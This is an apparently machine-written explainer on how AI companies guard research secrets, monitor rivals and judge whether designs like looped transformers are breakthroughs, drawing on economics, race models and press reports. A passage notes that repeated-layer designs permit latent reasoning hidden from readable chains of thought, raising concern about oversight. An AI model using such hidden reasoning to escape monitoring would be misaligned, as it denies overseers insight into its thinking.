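# How AI developers monitor rivals' research and anticipate architectural breakthroughs

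## What AI developers keep from each other, and what counts as a breakthrough

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and DeepSeek and Zhipu are among their Chinese competitors. These companies sell access to their models and publish test scores and safety documents, but the American ones in particular disclose little about how they build their strongest systems. Each company therefore has to infer what the others know from incomplete evidence. A company that misses a better design may spend billions of dollars training models with a worse one.

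### How a transformer works

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are learned during training. The architecture is the network's design, which determines what computations it performs, in what order, and how information passes between them. Two models can have the same architecture but entirely different weights, as two copies of a spreadsheet template can hold different figures.

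Most leading language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined as a weighted sum. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the key of every token, which gives a score for each pair, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d_k standing for the length of a key, the whole operation is

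Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax turns scores into weights, and dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. In the sentence "the committee postponed the vote because its chair was ill", attention lets the representation of "its" draw mostly on "committee", however many words separate them.

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, so a text of n tokens needs n² scores. That is a million for 1,000 tokens and a hundred million for 10,000. (In a model that generates text, a token may draw only on the tokens before it, which roughly halves the count but doesn't change how fast it grows.) This was a good trade-off in 2017. The older recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, taking n steps in sequence, whereas attention handles all positions at once and suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues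 noted that attention also took less computation than recurrence when the text had fewer tokens than each representation had numbers. Their representations had 512 numbers, and they were translating single sentences. Models now take in whole books and code repositories, so the quadratic growth has become a standing reason to look for something better. The 2017 paper already suggested letting each token draw only on its neighbours. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but distant tokens can influence each other only through many layers.

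Between attention steps, a transformer passes every token through the same block of ordinary layers. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many parallel blocks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Because only part of the network runs for any one token, a developer can add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. With 64 experts and four in use at a time, a token passes through one sixteenth of the experts' parameters. The idea is older than the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier translation model of this type. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited DeepSeek with pushing the method further than before.

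### What else a developer can hide

Besides its models' architecture, a developer may hide their weights, training data and training methods. It may also hide which lines of research it is pursuing, how much computing power it has reserved for them and when it plans to release the results.

The secrets AI developers keep from each other differ in how they get out and in how useful they are to whoever obtains them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, groups architectures and training methods together as algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. The term excludes weights, raw data and compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model). A thief who copies a weight file has a working model at once. Someone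 who learns an insight has nothing to run, but can apply it to every later model if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. Weights are stored in large files on guarded servers, while an insight may be recorded in code and slides and known to a few dozen employees. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in a casual conversation, and the RAND researchers give attention as an example.

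They also separate insights by how easily outsiders can see them. Every user could see that models were reasoning at length before answering once such models went on sale, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product. Studying a rival's products therefore gives a company a skewed sample of what the rival knows, weighted towards ideas that show in a model's behaviour.

### Three sizes of advance

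Most advances are routine efficiency gains. Developers measure them with the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match the old one's performance. In Amodei's example, a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of the same performance to $5 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. Companies tend to spend the savings on training a better model rather than cutting their budgets.

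*LeRoPE* (2026) is typical of published research on architecture, much of which adjusts one part of a nine-year-old design and leaves the rest unchanged. It changes the component that gives a transformer information about word order, replacing fixed settings with ones that the model learns. Vaswani and colleagues tried a learned version of their own word-order component in 2017 and found almost no difference.

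A single multiplier can mislead, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces it with a function, f(C): a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with compute C/f(C). If f rises with C, a method that looks trivial in a small experiment becomes valuable in a large one, and if f falls, a gain seen in a small experiment shrinks. A developer who hears that a rival has "a 2x" therefore learns little without knowing the scale. Measurement also adds error. The *LeRoPE* researchers trained models at sizes a factor of ten or more apart in compute, and they warn that drawing straight lines between such distant points overstates the multiplier.

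New training methods can produce abilities that no plausible efficiency gain would have, and reasoning models are the standard example. According to Amodei, from 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. In 2024 they added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers and is rewarded for correct results. Scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply, and because spending on the new stage was still tiny, raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million produced large gains. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The underlying network could stay a transformer, so a competitor watching only for new architectures could have missed the largest change of that year.

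An architectural shift is a design change large enough to alter the pace of progress or the kind of abilities models have. The transformer is the clearest example. It beat the best earlier translation systems with a fraction of their training compute, and it then became the basis for nearly everything that followed, though that later influence was not visible in 2017. Such shifts are hard to recognize early because people can judge whether a design has altered the pace of progress only by comparing that pace with the one they expected, usually some years later.

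Whether DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, counts as a breakthrough depends largely on how fast costs were already expected to fall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek's models came close to leading American ones with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Amodei disputed ratios of that order, and argued that costs for a given level of ability were already falling about fourfold a year. On a generous estimate, V3 was a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. The fourfold rate was a guess by the head of a competing company, in an essay defending export controls on chips. The RAND researchers use a threefold rate, which would put a sixfold saving on trend. At either rate, a tenfold saving would be somewhat ahead of the trend but far from a break with it. V3 looks like a set of very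 good routine gains that happened to arrive together, from a company few people were watching.

The hardest current case is the looped transformer, which some call recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a looped one repeats some of them. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discussed the design after reports that OpenAI had used it to build GPT-6 Astra. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, considers the excitement about looped transformers overdone. In a separate post, Raschka described Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of 44 layers with the parameters of 22.

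*Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese portal Sina, takes the opposite view. It describes Zhipu's GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released on 23 November 2026 that runs 28 of its layers twice, and credits it with matching models of two to three trillion parameters. Even if that is right, the saving is in parameters, whereas a compute multiplier measures savings in computation. Running one layer twice takes as much arithmetic as running two layers once. The article's more relevant figure comes from Zhipu's trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, where about 10% more training compute brought marked gains in mathematics and science, along with shorter written reasoning.

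For now, the looped transformer is probably best classed as an efficiency gain that could grow into an architectural shift. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has played down the change. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, reports him as saying that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which points to a modest change. But the definition of an architectural shift also covers a change in the kind of abilities models have, and extra passes through the same layers allow more latent reasoning, which happens in a model's internal numbers and never appears as text. A developer that went from two passes to fifty would have a different sort of system with the same basic parts.

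### From open papers to closed reports

The 2017 transformer paper gave enough detail for Google's competitors to rebuild the design, and they did. Vaswani and colleagues specified the number of layers (six to read the input and six to write the output), the size of each component, the formula for adjusting the learning rate, the training data and the hardware, which was one machine with eight Nvidia chips running for three and a half days. A footnote recorded which researcher had contributed which idea. OpenAI used the design for its GPT models, whose name includes a "T" for transformer.

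OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further with human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The report does not indicate how much weight each reason carried, and outsiders cannot infer it from the omission because either reason could explain it. Other developers followed, including Google DeepMind, which reportedly placed an embargo on some of its research papers. By late 2025, companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly grading of what developers disclose. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called that a significant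 fall from the year before. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general terms and does not describe the architecture.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Direct evidence of a rival's design would be an internal document or an account from someone who worked on the model. Companies guard their documents and bind their staff to confidentiality, and ideas that leak in conversation leave no record. OpenAI's Astra is a rare case in which a design detail reached the public within days of a release, though the public account is incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, recounts how the technology publication The Information first reported the detail. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the use of looping so that the model's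 reasoning stayed legible, and Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

A matching design does not prove that one company learned from another. Zhipu released its looped model twelve weeks after The Information's report, but 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), summarising a broker's note nine days after the report, stated that Zhipu had already completed early experiments in the same direction. Academic work on looping goes back to 2018, so both companies may have read the same papers.

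Researchers who study how AI developers watch one another have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. Economic theory can explain when a firm gains from secrecy and how it might respond to a rival's progress, but it cannot establish what any particular company did. Company records and press reports partly show what rules companies set for publication and how much effort they put into following competitors. Court files contain sworn testimony, but only about disputes that reach court. Hiring data show who changed jobs, but not what they knew.

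Outsiders can also infer parts of a model's design from its speed, price and outputs. They can count the months between one company's release and a rival's response, though a release may come long after the discovery behind it. Controlled experiments, which train an old and a new design side by side, are the best check on whether a gain is real, but few people outside the large companies can afford to run them at the scale that matters. Forecasts extrapolate past rates of progress and depend on the assumption that those rates will hold. Laws and company safety plans document which features of present models regulators and developers rely on, such as the amount of compute in a training run or a chain of thought that people can read. A new architecture could change either one.

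## Economic theory: why firms hide research and what watching a rival does

Any number of companies can use the same idea at once, and the company that paid for the research can't take it back once others know it. Economists usually conclude that firms will invest too little in research unless they can keep some of the benefit to themselves for a while, a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A patent lets a firm do this by law, and secrecy lets it do so until others learn the idea. For an AI developer, secrecy means a period in which it alone can use the idea to train better or cheaper models.

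### How firms protect their inventions

Much of the evidence on how companies protect their innovations comes from a 1994 survey of American manufacturers. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent questionnaires to 3,240 research laboratories and received 1,478 replies. They asked managers what share of their innovations from the previous three years each method had protected effectively. The shares add up to more than 100% because firms often combine methods, for instance by keeping a product secret until its launch and then relying on being first to sell it.

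| Method of protection | New products | New production processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (being first) | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Patents came last of the major methods because competitors can often design around them and a patent has to disclose how the invention works. Among respondents, 24% named disclosure as their main reason for not patenting their most recent unpatented invention. Secrecy was well ahead for production processes, which customers never see. Customers don't see a model's training method either, or much of its architecture if the developer sells access to the model and keeps the weights private.

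Firms had also become more secretive. In a 1983 Yale survey, secrecy ranked first or second among ways to protect new products in none of 33 comparable industries, and by 1994 it did in 24 of them. One manufacturer told Cohen and colleagues that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap", but they did not know why firms had come to rely on it more.

These figures cover factories in the 1990s and rest on managers' judgement of what was effective. They also count every innovation equally, whatever its value. Cohen and colleagues note that a tenth of a firm's innovations can bring in most of its profit. In that case, the averages don't show whether secrecy protected the most profitable ones.

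### Why firms publish anyway

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The leading developers have become much more closed since then, but the reasons he gave for publishing still apply. Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers, and the most talented young researchers have the most to gain. An employer that forbids publication has to compensate them in some other way or accept weaker recruits.

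Publishing also lets a company benefit from work it doesn't pay for. The companies Bostrom described had released the software platforms they used for machine learning. If outsiders adopt a company's tools and designs, the company can use their improvements, hire people who already know its methods and influence what becomes standard. Google's competitors built their businesses on the transformer, but outside researchers have spent nine years refining it, and Google can use whatever they publish.

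A firm can profit from an idea even after its rivals copy it. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach ore it already owns. It profits even if other mining companies copy the technique, though less than if they had to pay for it. Similarly, an AI developer with more chips than anyone else benefits more from a published efficiency gain than a competitor with a tenth of the hardware. Copying also takes time and effort, so the inventor has a head start even without secrecy.

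Cohen and colleagues heard in interviews of companies that published part of an invention, to stop anyone else from patenting it, and kept the rest secret. A detailed paper from an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer is open in general. The developer may have published what it expected rivals to find soon anyway.

### How quickly secrets get out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms on when their rivals learned of their plans and inventions. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, so they would usually hear about a two-year project before it was finished. Once a firm had the new product or process, rivals generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

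Firms may know about an invention well before they use it. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), measured how long other organisations took to cite a piece of research. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Citations appear only after someone has built on the work and written it up, which probably explains why these lags are much longer than Mansfield's. None of these figures should be applied to AI, where the measured delays are mostly shorter.

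Employees can take a firm's knowledge with them to a new job. In a 1999 law review article, Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the older technology cluster around Boston. California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor, while Massachusetts courts did enforce them. Each Californian firm lost some secrets to its neighbours and gained some of theirs, and on Gilson's account the region as a whole benefited.

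In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law played some part. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because outside the computer industry Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. The study also didn't measure whether workers took secrets with them, though recent lawsuits between AI companies provide some evidence on that.

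### Doing research in order to understand a rival's

A leaked idea is of little use to a company that can't judge it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase to mean a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Part of their evidence came from the psychology of learning, including an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did.

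A company's own research therefore produces both its own results and the ability to understand other people's. This gives a developer a reason to run small experiments on designs it doesn't expect to use. If a team has already trained small looped transformers and hears that a rival has trained a large one, it will know which problems the rival must have solved and roughly how large the gain could be, instead of having to start from the published papers. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that neglects a field early may find it very hard to enter later, partly because it won't recognize the signs that the field has become important.

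Cohen and Levinthal also considered who inside a firm should monitor outside developments. Many firms rely on "gatekeepers", a few people who do this and explain what they learn to everyone else. That works less well when technology is changing fast and nobody knows which team will need a given piece of news, so they recommended exposing a broad range of staff to outside developments in those conditions. Frontier AI research fits that description, which suggests that a small competitive-intelligence office would miss things that ordinary researchers would notice by reading papers and talking to friends.

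A firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends on information moving freely between its teams. A company that divides its staff into sealed groups to prevent leaks restricts that movement, which makes outside knowledge harder to use.

### What plugging leaks is worth

Suppose a developer finds a useful design, and each month there is an 8% chance that rivals find it independently and a 4% chance that it leaks to them. If these chances stay constant and add up, rivals have a 12% chance of getting the design each month, and it stays secret for an average of 1/0.12, or about 8.3 months. If the developer stopped every leak, only independent discovery would remain, and the average would rise by about four months to 1/0.08, or 12.5 months.

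Suppose the developer normally finds one such idea a month. It then has about 8.3 ideas that no rival has if there are leaks, and 12.5 if there are none. But stopping leaks requires closed teams, restricted documents and fewer conversations, which slow research. If the developer finds a third fewer ideas as a result, it is back to 8.3 exclusive ideas and has fewer ideas overall. Halving the leaks is a more realistic goal. Ideas would then stay exclusive for 10 months on average, but a slowdown of one sixth would cancel the gain.

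The result depends heavily on how easily rivals could find the idea themselves. If their chance of doing so were 1% a month, stopping the same leaks would extend the secret's life from 20 months to 100. If it were 30%, stopping them would extend it only from 2.9 months to 3.3. Strict secrecy therefore makes sense for a few ideas that rivals are unlikely to find, and much less for the rest. It is difficult to identify those few ideas without knowing what rivals are working on.

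All the rates here are made up, though 4% is not extreme for leaks. Mansfield's average of about a year would correspond to roughly 8% a month. The example also understates the value of a lead, because it treats the secret as worthless from the day a rival learns it, even though the rival still has to build something with it.

### How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

Monitoring also affects how companies behave towards each other. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may skip safety tests to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* and were surprised to find that more information tends to make the race more dangerous.

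In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when µ is low.

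Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = µ/(2e), which here equals 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

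If each team knows only its own capability, x, a strong team will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. A weak team can win only by taking risks, and then only against another weak team. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at x/2, and the probability of disaster is 33%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The stronger team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the other has no reason to undercut it. With e = 1, its safety level equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1, so a team ahead by 0.25 takes only a quarter of the possible precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 42%.

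Moving from private to public information can also lower the risk in this model. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, which make the teams less hostile and risk-taking more important, the formulas give a risk of 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Having no information is still safest, and Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers constantly measure their own progress, which rules that case out and leaves the question of whether they are safer when they can also see each other's progress.

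Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argued that they usually are. They objected to the assumption that the team with the highest score wins for certain, since research involves luck. In their version, which has two competing states, each side's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and the first side wins with probability

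exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the outcome is a coin toss whatever the two sides do. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. With m = 6, a side ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

In this model, public information leads rivals to compete less if they find that they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they find that they are close. The second effect is larger only when small leads nearly decide the race. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and less safe above it.

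In the historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, a race sped up both when a country learned its rival's position and when it could not see that position. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind but close, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, sped up the American satellite programme. In the missile race of the same years, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built rapidly in response, and found in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, but their model leaves out the mistaken beliefs that were also involved.

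The two models disagree because they differ on how decisive a small lead is. In AI so far, it has rarely been decisive. Companies regularly overtake one another and most gains are modest, so better knowledge of rivals should on balance make developers less inclined to cut corners. That would change if developers believed that the first company to automate its own research would stay ahead permanently, because each would then treat a lead of a few weeks as worth almost any risk. Neither model describes commercial monitoring very well, because both compare situations in which both sides are informed with situations in which neither is. A company that studies its rivals gets partial information about them, and they may not have the same information about it.

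Monitoring can also show a company how a rival's system works, which helps it catch up. Bostrom's main concern about openness was that it would help all developers catch up at once. If they all have the same algorithms, the leader can't pause without losing its place. He imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead would have time to build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would not. Secrecy preserves time for such work, but it also makes it more likely that a small group will control the technology. Bostrom thought this could be important, depending on a person's values and on whose preferences they expect would prevail. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but was much less sure about algorithms.

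But a narrower gap can also reduce the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing rival is. A hostile rival that is far behind may see recklessness as its only chance, and would take fewer risks if it were closer.

### Learning that something is possible

The early history of nuclear weapons is the most studied case of one side learning another's technical secrets. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several historians, General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the report safe because it omitted the most advanced technical details. His critics replied that the general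 outline would save the Soviet Union time. The report showed the scale of effort needed and hinted at which methods worked, and its omissions suggested which ones didn't. The historian Michael Gordin judged the critics "more right than wrong".

Soviet spies supplied many of the missing details. They passed on about 10,000 pages, including two separate descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of that design. Wartime military security did not prevent these leaks, so a company probably can't stop every leak either.

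Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. David Holloway estimated that it saved two to three years, and that without it the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Gordin pointed out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data did greatly reduce their uncertainty. Holloway also argued that Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen material because they were already so advanced, which is another example of absorptive capacity.

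For AI developers, the most relevant part is the value of knowing that something works. A researcher who knows that a problem has a solution will keep going after failures that would otherwise end the project, and a manager will keep funding the work. A company inevitably reveals that a solution exists when it releases a product with a visible new ability. In the invented example above, suppose that the release doubles rivals' monthly chance of finding the idea, from 8% to 16%. The secret then lasts 6.25 months on average even if nothing leaks, compared with 8.3 months with leaks but no release.

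The comparison has limits. Building a bomb took rare materials and huge factories, and communist conviction motivated the most important spies, which has no obvious equivalent in a dispute between two companies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also argues that the value of stolen ideas depends on how AI progresses. If progress comes mainly from training larger models, a rival with the chips needs few secrets, but if it comes from a handful of abstract insights, a single conversation could be very valuable. The essay adds that the judgement of which research directions are promising is very hard to steal, because good researchers can't fully explain it. A successful product gives competitors a little of that judgement by showing them one direction that worked.

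## Company records and press reports: publication limits and the watch on competitors

Outsiders know only some of the rules AI developers use to decide what research to withhold. Anthropic has publicly explained its policy, but most of what outsiders know about the rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What developers withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of research papers and was holding some back for six months. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically sensitive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary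 of the newspaper's report. Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main family of models. DeepMind defended the changes, saying that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

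Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats what a researcher still at DeepMind told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...". That is one person's guess, but a six-month embargo wouldn't have kept the transformer secret for good. In the invented example from the economics of leaks, rivals had a 12% chance of obtaining an idea each month, so they would already have about half of the embargoed ideas when the papers came out. An embargo of this length protects the first months of use, and publishing afterwards gives up fairly little.

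Several news sites carried the story, but they all relied on the Financial Times's interviews, so they count as one source. Unnamed scientists can credibly describe a rule they had to follow. They are less reliable on how many papers the rule stopped, because each of them saw only a few cases, and on why managers adopted it. People who have left a company may also be the ones who liked its policies least. Carlini, a security researcher who left DeepMind, wrote under his own name in *Career update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and he blamed a leadership that didn't share his view of how scientists should publish. His account supports the claim that publishing became harder, but it doesn't confirm the length of the embargo.

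DeepMind's reported reasons for its policy are commercial. Former researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Hiding poor results protects Google's reputation but does nothing for safety. Google's reason for withholding research on OpenAI's weaknesses is less clear, since publishing it might have embarrassed a competitor. Perhaps Google wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which OpenAI exposed weaknesses in Gemini.

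Anthropic cited safety as its reason for limiting publication. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into work on capabilities, which makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and work on making them safe. Capabilities research included anything that made language models more efficient or improved reinforcement learning, so it covered most of what a rival would want to know about architecture and training. Anthropic published its safety research but generally didn't publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

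A purely commercial company might have set the same publication limits, since safety research reveals less to competitors. A decision that cost the company money would be better evidence of a safety motive, and Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Claude may be an example. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly known models had narrowed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic may have lost a chance to be first by waiting, although this is the company's own account of its motives.

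Anthropic's commercial reasons for secrecy have grown since then. In a close reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI. By this account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan would have good reason to hide a better training method even if it had no safety concerns, so outsiders can no longer infer much about Anthropic's motives from its secrecy about such methods.

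OpenAI also restricts what its own staff know. In July 2025 the Financial Times, again citing unnamed people, described a practice called "tenting". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* explains that only employees formally "read in" to a project, even among senior staff, may see its materials or discuss it. OpenAI had used the system for o1, its first reasoning model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its wider security programme after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, allegedly developed with the help of data from ChatGPT. OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners, kept some systems off outside networks and vetted staff more closely.

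These measures protect trade secrets and can also improve safety, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict. One person told the Financial Times that employees at first had access to everything or nothing. OpenAI later gave more people access to the particular projects they needed, the person said, so it seems to have found the strictest version too disruptive.

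A developer can also keep a whole model to itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which it did not plan to release for months. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that companies will withhold models more often as the models become useful for AI research, since selling access would give competitors the same research tool. If so, a rival that studies only released products will underestimate the leader by a growing margin.

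The best source of figures on disclosure is the December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. Its results page lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero on basic information about their models, a category that includes size and architecture. Anthropic isn't among them, but a company can earn points in that category without describing its architecture.

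The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates how much companies reduced their disclosure. The index added four new companies, all of which scored poorly, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. The researchers also replaced many of their questions and made several harder. Still, some companies did withdraw information. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the larger companies, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The index doesn't show why companies withhold information. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, apparently because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

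### How they follow each other's work

The easiest way to follow a competitor is to read what it publishes. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek is a documented example. Models with open weights reveal more than papers do, because anyone who downloads the files can see how many layers a model has and how they connect, but the files show much less about training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most closely studied open-weight developers, scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

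Inspecting open-weight models favours the leading companies. In the September 2026 ranking that Mozilla cites, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so the leaders could take apart their closest followers' models without exposing their own. A leader is therefore unlikely to miss a new architecture that first appears in an open-weight model, but more likely to miss one that another leader has found.

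Developers can also compare a competitor's product with their own. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, through which software sends requests to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, drawing on a WIRED report, says that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing and requests for harmful material. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code, its programming assistant, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing products.

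According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that testing other companies' systems was "industry standard" and helped OpenAI measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic largely agreed, since it promised to keep providing access for benchmarking and safety tests. The companies disagreed about where testing ends and product development begins. For example, OpenAI's engineers can use a benchmark score showing that Claude writes better code than an unfinished GPT-5 to decide what to work on next.

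This is some of the firmest evidence that developers watch one another, because named representatives of both companies spoke about it and OpenAI acknowledged the testing. But such testing shows only how well a rival's model performs. Developers need other methods to infer a model's design from its speed, price and answers, or to distil it by training a new model on those answers. Access can also end at short notice. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a maker of programming software, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

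Job advertisements are public too, and they have to describe the work to attract applicants. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the vacancies that leading developers listed in early March 2026. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, so their work shows what a competitor could learn this way but not that any competitor tried.

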